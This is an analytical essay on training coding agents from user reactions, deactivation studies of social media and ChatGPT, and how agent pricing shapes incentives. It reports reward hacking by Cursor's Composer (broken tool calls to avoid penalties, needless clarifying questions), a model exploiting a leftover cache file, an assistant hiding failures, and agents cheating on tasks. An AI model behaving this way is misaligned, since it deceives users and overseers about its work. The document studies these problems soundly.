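Cursor keeps the details of its reward secret. Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, said on Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* only that Cursor looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" about the model's work. Heule and Katz's *Continually improving our agent harness* describes two measures Cursor uses in A/B tests, and the reward probably resembles them. "Keep Rate" is the fraction of the agent's code that remains in the user's project after fixed intervals. For the other, a language model reads the user's next message. A request for the next feature suggests that the work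 was fine, while a pasted error report suggests that it wasn't.

Keep Rate, like YouTube's watch time, is a behavioral proxy for approval. It is probably the better proxy, because programmers who leave bad code in place may have to deal with it later.

### Small gains on measures close to the reward

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test among users who let the editor choose their model. The post gives only percentage changes, so the examples below use invented starting values and treat each change as a percentage of the starting value.

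| Measure | Reported change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's edits that persist | +2.28% | 800 in 1,000 → 818 |
| Dissatisfied follow-ups | −3.13% | 100 in 1,000 → 97 |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% | 30 seconds → 26.9 |

Jackson and colleagues do not report the number of participants, the length of the test or the margins of error. The first two measures are close to what the training rewarded, a weakness that OpenAI's test of HH shared. A programmer who silently gives up on the agent sends no dissatisfied follow-up. The test did not measure whether the finished programs worked, whether the code was secure or how long whole jobs took.

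The live loop also accounts for only part of Composer's training. In a simulation, Cursor can have the model try the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the attempts. A real user sees only one attempt, so an unhappy reaction may mean that the work was poor or that the task was hard, and Cursor needs large batches of reactions to tell which. The model must also be good before live training starts, or nobody will use it. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied infrastructure for Composer 2, called live training "the cherry on top". Composer still learned two ways to earn reward during live training without doing better work.

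### Broken tool calls that escaped a penalty

Cursor originally discarded any training example in which Composer wrote an invalid tool call, such as a garbled request to read a file.

Suppose Composer makes 100 attempts at a very hard task. Ten succeed, 85 fail and five contain an invalid call. Training makes the ten successes more likely and the 85 failures less likely, and leaves out the other five. Because the probabilities must add up to 100%, some of the probability removed from failures goes to invalid calls, and the next batch contains more of them. This hardly happens on an easy task, because the probability goes to successes instead.

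Composer learned to write broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Users with hard tasks got no useful work, and their displeasure could not correct the model because Cursor discarded the examples with broken calls. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping those examples and giving them a negative reward.

### Why asking a question always won

Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. Because a clarifying question contains no edit, it carried no risk of a penalty, and Composer learned to ask one when an edit was risky. Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but Jackson and colleagues write that "a particular quirk" of the reward meant the incentive to ask never reversed, and that editing rates would have fallen sharply if Cursor had not intervened.

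They do not explain the quirk, but a hypothetical reward shows how such a quirk could work. Suppose an edit earns 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user removes it, and a question earns 0. An edit with probability *p* of being kept then earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average. Suppose also that the user always answers, and that the answer makes the edit at least slightly more likely to be right.

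| Request | *p* without asking | *p* after asking | Edit now | Ask first | Ask first, if a question costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Ordinary | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Very clear | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.82 |

Asking first scores highest in every row, even when the request is very clear, because the question carries no penalty and the answer helps a little. A second question would then score higher than an edit for the same reason. Subtracting 0.1 for the user's time makes asking worthwhile only for the ambiguous request.

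Cursor caught the decline by monitoring how often Composer made edits, and changed the reward. CharacterFlywheel describes the opposite problem, in which predicted thumbs-up ratings undervalued clarifying questions.

### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues concede that live training gives a model more to exploit, because any step between a user's reaction and the reward may contain a loophole. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with. A model that cheats on a simulated task gets a higher score, whereas people with work to do will object, so each attempted hack helps reveal a flaw in the system.

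Cursor's simulated training supports part of this. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes exercises in which the model had to rebuild a feature deleted from a program. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and used it to recover part of the deleted code. When a user asks for a new feature, there is no hidden answer to find. Users can also catch some false claims quickly. A programmer who is told that a crash is fixed can run the program to check, whereas users in the simulation by Williams and colleagues had no way to test the booking assistant's claims.

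The argument depends on the reward being one that "truly captures what users want", and in both hacks it didn't. Users may well have been annoyed, but the reward did not reflect this, and Cursor had to change its training to stop the hacks. Both were also fairly easy to notice because users did not get the edits they had asked for, whereas users would not report a hack that left them satisfied.

### Faults that users leave in place

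Insecure code can run well, and code that is hard to maintain may cause no trouble for months. Users mostly complain about faults that show up sooner. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) sorted the reasons for negative feedback on coding agents and found that 56.6% were errors in carrying out the task and 21.1% were misunderstandings of the request. The team scores its agents on six kinds of fault, none of them specifically about security or maintainability.

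Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, ran automatic checks on 302,600 code changes that AI assistants, including Cursor, had made in public projects. They found that 22.7% of the problems these changes introduced were still in the latest version of the project. Keep Rate would count such code as a success. Most of the problems were minor, since 89.3% were "code smells", patterns that make code harder to maintain, and the study does not show that people would have written better code. But some were serious, such as when GitHub Copilot used a constant it had never defined, which caused an error when the program ran. A maintainer fixed that error more than three weeks later, whereas Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour.

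Programmers may also keep insecure code because they believe it is secure. *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) cites an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. Other experiments have had mixed results on whether assistants make code less secure.

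Some of the harm to users appears later. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 public projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that did not. Adopters added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but the gain faded after two months. Warnings from automatic checks had a lasting rise of 30%, and code complexity had one of 42%. The extra warnings came largely from the larger amount of code, but complexity was about 9% higher even after the researchers accounted for project size and pace of work. They also found that complexity and warnings slowed later work.

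These projects adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, before Cursor published its method for Composer, and their programmers could choose models from several companies. The study therefore can't show that live training makes code worse, but it does show a harm that appears long after the user reactions Composer is trained on. At one release every five hours, Cursor could ship 144 versions in a month. If each version made code 0.1% more complex, complexity would rise by about 15% over the month, and a test that compared each version only with the previous one would probably miss the increase.

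Cursor could add a complexity score to the reward, but Jackson and colleagues say that models can game such a score by splitting code into artificially small functions. Using the score only to block bad releases would make training less likely to produce this behavior.

### When a task takes hours

Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for longer, with users returning every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be rarer but cover a complete result. Suppose 1,000 people each use the agent for eight hours. If they react every 20 minutes, Cursor gets 24,000 reactions. If they react every four hours, it gets 2,000, and the margin of error on the average reward is about 3.5 times as wide.

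Cursor learns more about what the user wanted from each of those 2,000 reactions, because a finished feature either works or doesn't, but the model gets less information about which step went wrong. Cursor found with Composer 2.5 that one failed tool call among hundreds barely changes the final reward. When training that model, Cursor inserted a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and trained the model to act without the hint as it would have acted with it. This method works only for mistakes that Cursor has identified, so it relies on the company's judgment as well as the user's.

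A task may also outlast the five-hour cycle, in which case the user is reacting to a version that Cursor has already replaced. Cassano expects that Cursor will have to lengthen the cycle as tasks get longer. Users who come back to hours of the agent's work will also have more code to review, and many will probably run the program and only skim the code. Their reactions would then depend more on whether the program works and less on whether it is secure or maintainable.

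### Later models and other companies

Cursor's newer models take on longer tasks. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*, reinforcement learning for that model gave more weight to problems that take many hours. It is unclear whether the live loop still runs. The May 2026 announcement of Composer 2.5 does not mention it, and Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, from July, describes reinforcement learning only in environments the company built. Grok 4.5's training data did include trillions of tokens from Cursor, including records of how developers work with agents, but a model can learn from such records without being rewarded for pleasing anyone.

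The Qwen Team has better evidence than Cursor that training on users' reactions can make an agent more capable. It labeled each stretch of an agent's logged work as positive, neutral or negative according to the user's feedback, then trained a model to favor the positive stretches and avoid the negative ones. On an internal set of software tasks, the model solved 28.1%, compared with 14.8% for a model that only imitated the logs. The score doesn't depend on user approval, so the gain can't come just from pleasing people. On tasks the model failed, an AI judge also gave it higher marks for communication, whereas the simulated booking assistant had learned to hide its failures when trained on approval. But the team trained on stored logs, so its result is weaker evidence about a live loop like Cursor's.

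*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a code-completion model at Tencent that learns from the code a programmer finally leaves where the model made a suggestion, rather than from how the programmer reacted. The share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Because the model learns to reproduce the programmer's own solution, making a broken tool call or asking a needless question doesn't help it. However, the method treats the final code as correct, so if a programmer overlooks a security hole, the model learns to write it.

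## What happens when people stop using a feed or an assistant

Clicks, ratings, return visits and the code that users keep come from people using a product, so they can't show how those people would have fared without it. To find out, researchers have paid randomly chosen social media users to stop for a few weeks and compared them with users who carried on. In 2026 a Stanford-led group ran the same kind of experiment with ChatGPT.

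### Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues had people deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. These people spent more time with family and friends and more time watching television alone. Their subjective well-being rose and their political views became less polarized, but they knew less about the news.

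People who stopped using Facebook for the experiment used it less afterward and put a lower price on access to it. They may have overestimated its benefits or lost the habit. Either way, the price people put on a product while they are using it may overstate how much they would miss it.

Before the 2020 election, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues ran a much larger study as part of the same collaboration with Meta that tested chronological feeds. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025) reports on 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform and were willing to leave it for $25 a week. The researchers offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off for six weeks, and offered the rest, the control group, $25 to stay off for only the first week. Because everyone stopped for at least a week, both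 groups knew the study was about quitting, which reduces the risk that one group would give the answers it thought the researchers wanted.

At the end, participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. Leaving Facebook improved a combined index of these answers by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the study's 61 outcomes.

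These effects are small. Leaving Facebook would move a typical user from the 50th percentile of emotional state to about the 52nd. Psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioral therapy improve well-being by 0.27 standard deviations on average, more than four times as much. Seven earlier experiments, including the one from 2018, found an average improvement of 0.11 standard deviations, but they were far smaller and less precise.

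The effects may be larger for some groups than on average. Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved emotional state by 0.111 standard deviations, although the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance.

People who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on its app, but only 9 fewer minutes on phone apps altogether. Those who left Instagram moved all of their 20 minutes a day to other apps. The study therefore mostly compares using Facebook and Instagram with using TikTok, YouTube and the web. If those are also bad for people, giving up all of them might help more.

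Leaving also had drawbacks. *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott and Gentzkow, 2024) reports that people who left took less part in politics, with most of the drop online, and that those who left Facebook knew less about general news.

### Why people stay on a platform they want gone

It is odd that people want money to leave a feed if leaving makes them slightly happier. They may stay on impulse, as in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues. They may also stay because everyone else is there, even if they don't lack self-control. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) tested this second explanation.

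They asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on three ways of giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The choices could have real consequences, because the researchers would carry out some of them. The average answers of current users were:

| What happens for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user leaves | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The user leaves, after other participating students have been offered money to leave | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
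| All participating students at the university leave, including the user | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

These platforms are worth about $50 a month to their users by the usual measure (first row). But 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay something for everyone to leave together. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people use a product they would prefer did not exist.

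A little algebra shows how both answers can be sincere. Call a user's well-being zero if TikTok does not exist. Let *U* be their well-being as a user and *N* their well-being as a non-user while everyone else stays. The price of leaving alone is *U* − *N*, and the value of TikTok's existence is *U*. If the campus stands in for the user's whole network, the average figures give:

*U* = −24 and *U* − *N* = 55, so *N* = −79

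TikTok's existence makes the average user $24 worse off, but they keep using it because they would be $79 worse off as the only person without it.

This means that people's use of a product doesn't show that they benefit from it. A return visit shows at most that *U* is greater than *N*, and a company can widen that gap by making life worse for people who stay away. Its retention would then rise while everyone's welfare fell. Individual deactivation experiments have the same limitation, because people who leave Facebook on their own still miss whatever their friends post there. If everyone left, the gain might be larger than 0.060.

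The dollar figures are less certain than the general finding. Only about half of the students who began the surveys agreed to join the deactivation study. The collective shutdown would go ahead only if the researchers recruited two-thirds of a university's students, and participants in the Instagram study put the chance of that at about 45%. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that, when asked directly, 57% of Instagram users but only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without the platform. The TikTok figure is well below the 60% who would pay for a shutdown on campus.

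Students put a large positive value on the existence of navigation apps, and only 5% wanted a world without them, so it is unlikely that the method itself produces negative values. Among people who used TikTok or Instagram but wished it didn't exist, the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out. An assistant that answers private questions is probably more like a navigation app, because nobody is left out of a conversation by not using it.

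### Two weeks without ChatGPT

For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. They randomly assigned 306 people to stop using them for fourteen days and 319 to stop for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. OpenAI helped fund the payments but had no role in the design or analysis.

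Few of these people relied on ChatGPT for company. Of the group, 84.4% used it most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

Even so, two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations compared with the control group (p = 0.03), enough to move a typical participant from the 50th percentile of loneliness to the 46th. People who stopped also met more people in person and felt more supported. On average they did not spend significantly more time socializing, but the gap between the groups widened over the two weeks. Two weeks after they could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

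Some participants explained that they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues when they would normally have asked ChatGPT. Others said they had fewer distractions. If the first explanation is right, an assistant can do every task well and still leave its user lonelier, because the user no longer needs to ask other people for help. A company that measured only completed tasks would not detect that loneliness.

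#### What it cost them

The study found few drawbacks to stopping, but it did not measure the most likely one, a drop in how much participants got done or how good their work was. Participants without AI worked about as many hours as the control group did with it, but they may have put off difficult jobs until they could use ChatGPT again. A colleague who helped with the brainstorming also gave up time that the study did not count. When those who had stopped described their social lives, 41.5% of the answers mentioned improvement, 42.3% little or no change, and 8.8% a worse or mixed experience.

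The payment also affected who took part. Someone who earns hundreds of dollars a week with ChatGPT's help would refuse $40 to give it up, so the study probably left out many of those who benefit most. The $25 offer in the Facebook study had a similar effect, though fewer people depend on Facebook for work.

#### How firm the result is

The p-value implies that the true reduction in loneliness could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.19 standard deviations. Only 74% of the control group finished the final survey, compared with 86% of those who stopped for two weeks. If the control participants who dropped out had busy social lives, those who remained would be lonelier than the original group, and stopping would seem to help more than it did. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they adjusted for the dropouts, but such adjustments correct only for differences they recorded.

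Loneliness is also self-reported, and participants knew whether they had stopped for a day or for two weeks. At the follow-up, the two-week group reported much less AI use than the control group. About half of all participants shared their ChatGPT records, which showed no significant difference in use between the groups. The records are too imprecise to prove the self-reports wrong, but they don't confirm them either. If people overstated how much they had cut back, they may also have overstated how much better they felt.

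The ChatGPT study found no significant effect on emotional state, but this doesn't show that ChatGPT is better for its users' mood than Facebook. At the follow-up, the estimate was 0.076 standard deviations, with a plausible range of about −0.07 to 0.22. Facebook's 0.060 is well inside that range, so a study of this size could easily have missed an effect as large as Facebook's. The comparison is also uneven, because people who left Facebook could switch to TikTok, while the ChatGPT users had to give up every assistant.

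### What the OpenAI and MIT trial randomized

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that did not ask anyone to stop using a chatbot. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or any topic of their choice).

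The trial can therefore show whether one version or topic is better than another. For the same amount of daily use, people who used either voice version ended up slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who typed. People who had personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who had open-ended ones. Even these comparisons are not purely random, because the version affected how long people talked and the researchers adjusted for that time.

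People with the engaging voice talked to ChatGPT for 6.16 minutes a day, 11% longer than people with the neutral voice. This extra engagement came without measurable harm, at least over four weeks at a few minutes a day.

Heavy users in the trial tended to have worse outcomes, including loneliness, less contact with other people and dependence on the chatbot, but this is only a correlation. Fang and colleagues controlled for how lonely people were at the start, but not for what happened to them during the month. Someone whose partner moved out in the second week might become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* acknowledges that the link with extended daily use is not causal.

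The trial also cannot show whether using ChatGPT is better than not using it, because every group had a chatbot. Average loneliness and socializing both fell during the four weeks, but the season or the holidays could explain both declines.

The deactivation studies give some reason to doubt that heavy use causes the harm. If it did, heavy users should gain most from stopping. In the ChatGPT study, the effect on loneliness did not depend on how much time people had been spending with AI each day, although it was larger for people with older accounts. Leaving Facebook or Instagram did not help heavy users significantly more than light users either. When Allcott and colleagues estimated the effects of social media from correlations in their own data, the results differed unpredictably from those of the experiment and sometimes had the wrong sign.

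### Taking away an agent that does a person's work

Nobody in these studies gave up an agent that was handling a large part of their job. Researchers could run the same test on people who have delegated their invoices, travel bookings or customer emails to an agent for several months. They would pay a random half to work without any agent for eight weeks and the rest to do so for one week. The payment would have to cover lost income, or the people who depend most on their agents would refuse to take part.

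Mood and loneliness would still be worth measuring, but the main question would be what happened to the work. Before the test, each person would list the tasks they expected to have. Afterward, reviewers who did not know the person's group would check which tasks were done correctly, including any that had been put off. Participants would also log the time they spent instructing the agent, checking its work and fixing mistakes.

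Here is an invented result for two people with 50 tasks each:

| | With the agent | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks done correctly | 45 | 39 |
| Tasks done wrongly | 5 | 1 |
| Tasks not done | 0 | 10 |
| Hours of the person's time | 10 | 25 |

The agent saves 15 hours and gets six more tasks right, but makes four more mistakes. If each mistake later takes three hours to repair, the saving shrinks to three hours. If each takes five, the person loses five hours overall but gets ten more tasks done. A study that ended before the mistakes were found would report the full 15 hours, so researchers would need to keep following the work for months after people got the agent back.

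The first week or two without the agent would also be misleading. A bookkeeper who has not prepared an invoice by hand for a year will be slow at first, and that slowness reflects the difficulty of switching more than the value of the agent. Eight weeks would give most people time to recover old routines, but would not show whether they had lost skills or contacts through years of delegation.

Taking agents away from individuals could also reproduce the trap that Bursztyn and colleagues found. A freelance translator who loses an agent while competitors keep theirs may lose clients, even if all the translators would be happier without agents. Researchers could ask each participant to name a price for giving up the agent alone and another for everyone in the same trade giving it up. They could also take agents away from whole teams to see whether colleagues talked to each other more and whether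 they spent their days answering questions the agent used to handle.

The test would need about 1,570 people in each group to detect an effect as small as the one on loneliness with a single final survey. Effects on working hours or errors might be much larger and so detectable with fewer people. With little extra work, a company that already logs return visits could also check whether the people who came back most often before the test lose the most when the agent is gone. If they lose no more than occasional users do, return visits are a poor measure of how much the agent helps.

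## How agents are paid for: subscriptions, advertising and completed work

Whether a company gains from return visits depends partly on how it makes money. YouTube and Facebook charge most users nothing and sell their attention to advertisers, so an extra hour of watching brings in money and costs the company little. People buy an agent to do tasks for them and want it to take less of their time, and each step the agent takes uses computing power, which its maker pays for. A company that made its customers' tasks take longer would annoy them and raise its own costs.

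This is probably the best argument that agents won't repeat the history of feeds, but it holds only for some ways of charging. AI companies use at least four, and OpenAI combines three of them: advertising, subscriptions and usage fees.

### What an extra hour is worth

Suppose an extra hour of use costs the company 20 cents in computing. One user pays nothing but sees eight ads in that hour, and advertisers pay 4 cents for each. A second pays $20 a month however much they use the product. A third pays $1 for each task the agent completes, and a fourth pays for computing at a rate of 40 cents an hour. The extra hour may go into a task that the agent should already have finished, or into a further task that it then completes. The company's gain or loss is:

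| How the user pays | Same task takes an hour longer | Agent completes one more task |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 8 × $0.04 − $0.20 = +$0.12 | +$0.12 |
| Flat subscription | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |
| Fee per completed task | −$0.20 | $1.00 − $0.20 = +$0.80 |
| Usage | $0.40 − $0.20 = +$0.20 | +$0.20 |

The company gains from a useful hour and loses from a wasted one only when it charges a fee per task. With advertising or usage billing, it earns the same from both. With a flat subscription, it loses the same on both, so its most profitable customer in the short run is one who pays and never logs in.

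In this example, an hour of computing costs 20 cents and each ad brings in 4 cents, so advertising is profitable only above five ads an hour. If an agent works while its user is at lunch, nobody sees any ads, and the company pays for the computing without earning ad revenue. A company that relies on advertising therefore does best when users stay at the screen, although many people hope agents will free them from having to do that.

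### Why Netflix tracks viewing that earns it nothing

The table leaves out next month. A subscriber who stops using a product will probably cancel, so an hour that costs 20 cents today may pay for itself by making renewal more likely. Netflix's subscribers pay a fee and can then watch as much as they like, yet its researchers still judge its recommender system by engagement. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, explain that engagement and variety in what people watch correlate strongly with long-term satisfaction and retention. That makes both of them good proxies for what the recommender is worth to the firm. (Netflix has also sold a cheaper plan with ads since 2022, but the paper cites a 2015 account of how much engagement is worth to the company.)

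Zielnicki and colleagues used the viewing records of two million American users to estimate how engagement would change if Netflix replaced its recommender. Going back to the kind of system it used ten years earlier would cut engagement by 4%. Recommending the most popular titles would cut it by 12%, and recommending titles at random would cut it by 16%. These figures come from a statistical model of viewers' choices, since Netflix did not switch its recommender off. In a separate randomized experiment, the model predicted fairly well which titles people would watch in place of others.

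Most of the benefit seems to come from good matching. A user who is recommended a title is much more likely to watch it than an average user who isn't. About 51% of that difference arises because the first user was more likely to watch it anyway, 42% because the recommendation affects that user more than it would others, and only 7% from the effect of recommending a title to any user. So engagement on Netflix may well be a better measure of welfare than engagement on a feed. But the paper counts a title as watched after a set number of minutes, whether or not the viewer was glad to have watched it. The researchers, all of whom Netflix had employed or paid, write that higher retention should also reflect greater consumer welfare, but they decline to make precise claims about the value to users.

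A subscription doesn't stop a company from pursuing engagement, but for an AI company, the cost of computing limits how much is profitable. If a subscriber pays $20 a month and uses $6 of computing, a renewal is worth $14. An extra hour of use that costs 20 cents is then profitable if it raises the chance of renewal by more than 0.20/14, or 1.4 percentage points. If each renewal leads to five more months on average, it is worth $70, and the threshold falls to 0.3 points. Streaming an extra hour of video costs Netflix so little that almost any increase in the chance of renewal would cover it.

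Users who notice that an agent has wasted their time are less likely to renew, so a subscription gives the company a reason to make the hours they spend with it useful. But it also tempts the company to do too little, because switching to a cheaper model or stopping early on a hard task saves part of the $6, and the company loses nothing if subscribers can't tell.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

On January 16, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads below ChatGPT's answers in the United States for free users and subscribers to its $8-a-month Go plan. Two days earlier, Google had said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app (Fortune, 2026).

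The tests began in February. At the end of August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put ad revenue at $1 billion a year and the number of advertisers in the tens of thousands. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that annualized ad revenue was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday. Both figures project revenue from a short period over a full year, so a busy shopping week can inflate them.

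*OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at $50 billion, so even $3 billion is only about 6% of the total.

An extra hour of free use may not make money yet. Ad revenue of $3 billion a year, spread over more than a billion weekly users, is a little under $3 per user. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* cites an estimate that OpenAI's computing cost more than $9 billion in 2025, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, or roughly $11 per user. The comparison is crude, because the $9 billion presumably also covers training new models and serving paying customers, who use more than their share. But ad revenue tripled in three months, and if it keeps growing faster than the cost of an answer, free use will become profitable.

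OpenAI has promised to label ads clearly, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers, prevent them from influencing those answers and give advertisers no access to private chats, according to *ChatGPT 广告年化收入运行率已达 10 亿美元* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site DoNews. OpenAI has also said it will always offer a plan without ads, though it may extend ads to other paid plans.

These promises protect the content of answers and the privacy of conversations. They don't limit how hard OpenAI may work to get people to read more answers, each of which is a place for an ad. Users have to rely instead on the Model Spec's loosely defined commitment against "non-beneficial time-on-site".

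In March, OpenAI (2026) reported that the ads had not affected consumer trust metrics and that users seldom dismissed them. These results are only weakly reassuring, because the test was less than two months old and Facebook needed a year to find out that extra notifications reduced engagement. Users may also seldom dismiss the ads because they have learned to ignore them.

Advertising may reward long sessions less in an assistant than on a social media feed. OpenAI tells advertisers that people come to ChatGPT with clear goals, such as choosing business software or planning a renovation. An ad next to such a question is probably worth more than one late in a long, unfocused chat, so OpenAI may gain most if people use ChatGPT to decide what to buy.

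If an agent compares twenty laptops and orders one for the user, the user never looks at a page where an ad could appear. An advertiser would have to pay to influence the agent's choice, and OpenAI could accept the money only by breaking its promise to keep ads out of ChatGPT's answers or by deciding that the promise doesn't cover purchases.

Most ChatGPT users are on plans with ads, so if OpenAI compares two models by average return rate across all users, the result will mostly reflect people whose visits bring in ad revenue. Subscribers who pay to avoid ads could still get a model chosen because it kept other people coming back.

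### Charging for usage

Businesses and developers often pay for the tokens a model reads and writes, and some also pay a fee for each user. In December, EconoTimes reported that OpenAI had offered California's state and local agencies its Enterprise product with half-price usage and without the usual monthly fee per user.

Under usage billing, the seller earns more when work takes longer or has to be repeated after failing. If each attempt at a task costs the customer $1 and succeeds with probability *p*, the customer needs 1/*p* attempts on average. A model that succeeds half the time therefore brings in $2 per finished task, while one that succeeds 80% of the time brings in $1.25. Improving the first model to match the second reduces the seller's revenue by 75 cents per finished task, so the seller comes out ahead only if the customer responds by bringing more tasks.

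Businesses that pay for agents see the bill and can often take their work to a competitor, whereas a feed's users spend time rather than money and get no bill. Sellers know this, and OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026) promotes the model GPT-5.6 Sol partly by saying that it set a record on a coding index with 54% fewer output tokens than another leading model.

A customer billed for two million tokens can't tell from the bill whether the job needed that many. Comparing suppliers won't reveal the excess if every supplier's agent uses slightly more tokens than necessary. The security startup Gray Swan now tests models for excessive token generation, which gives buyers some basis for comparison.

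Usage also counts toward the revenue figures that OpenAI uses to justify its spending. Landymore explains that OpenAI calculates annualized revenue by adding customers' projected usage to the money from active subscriptions. Insiders told him the figure was flat this fall because customers have not increased their spending. A manager who wants to raise that figure has a reason to welcome longer tasks.

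### OpenAI's proposal to count completed work

*A scorecard for the AI age*, which OpenAI published in July 2026, is mainly about a better measure than usage. Its author is Sarah Friar, the company's chief financial officer. Friar writes that the software market has long judged success by seats purchased, active users and renewed licenses, and that AI calls for a different measure, "work accomplished". A customer should start with one kind of job and define what "done" means for it. A support team might count resolved issues, and an engineering team might count code changes that pass their tests. The customer then calculates:

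cost per successful task = full cost of the work / number of tasks that met the standard

The full cost of an agent's work includes the time employees spend checking, repeating and repairing it, which can cost far more than the tokens. Suppose a company wants 100 sales reports. A cheap model charges 50 cents per report, but staff spend 20 hours at $40 an hour checking and fixing them, and 85 reports end up good enough. The cost is ($50 + $800)/85, or $10 per good report. A better model charges $2 per report, needs only 8 hours of staff time and yields 95 good reports. That comes to ($200 + $320)/95, or $5.47 per good report, so a buyer who compared only the models' prices would choose the more expensive option.

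Friar also suggests sorting results into those that are ready to use, those that need correction and those that a person has to finish. An agent scores well on these measures by getting the job right the first time, and return visits don't raise its score. These measures reflect user welfare much better than the number of daily active users does.

However, Friar's scorecard is advice to customers on how to judge their spending. It does not commit OpenAI to choosing its models this way or to charging only for successes. Six weeks later, OpenAI still cited its number of weekly active users in its announcement about ads. The scorecard's categories also depend on whether someone notices errors in time. A report with a wrong figure counts as ready to use if nobody spots the error, much as insecure code counts as a success for Cursor while programmers leave it in place.

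### When a customer gives up

Intercom and Sierra, which sell customer-service agents to businesses, tie their prices to results such as a resolved conversation. The seller, not the business, then pays for slow and failed work. But the seller and the business need a rule for deciding which conversations the agent has resolved, and people whose problem has been solved rarely come back to say so. The simplest rule is to count a conversation as resolved if the person leaves without asking for a human.

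Suppose a seller charges $1 per resolution under that rule and tests two versions of its agent on 1,000 conversations each. Version B makes it harder to reach a human.

| Outcome | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent solves the problem | 600 | 580 |
| Customer gets a human | 300 | 120 |
| Customer gives up | 100 | 300 |
| Counted as resolved | 700 | 880 |

Version B solves 20 fewer problems but earns $180 more. Its resolution rate rises from 70% to 88% while customers are worse off, so the metric drifts even though it doesn't measure engagement.

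A stricter rule could exclude anyone who writes again within a week. If half of those who gave up write again, version B still earns more, $730 against $650 for version A. A earns more only if the rule catches over 90% of those who gave up, because B has 200 more of them and only 20 fewer real solutions. Many of them will phone, shop elsewhere or drop the matter instead of writing again. Asking a random sample of customers whether they got what they needed would be more reliable, though it costs more and some won't answer.

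The business that buys the agent may not object to version B, since it pays for fewer human staff, and the person with the problem isn't a party to the contract. A business could even pay for a result its customers don't want, such as a fee for each subscriber the agent talks out of canceling. Such a contract would reward the tactics of the companion apps that pleaded with departing users.

Paying by result can also make an agent stop too soon. If the seller earns $1 per solved problem and another 10 cents of computing has a 5% chance of solving one, the seller can expect to earn only 5 cents by continuing and does better to give up. The same 5% chance is worth $2.50 to a customer with $50 at stake.

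### Agents that cheat to finish a task

An agent can also meet the definition of "done" without doing the job properly. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, includes a measure of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports rates ranging from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

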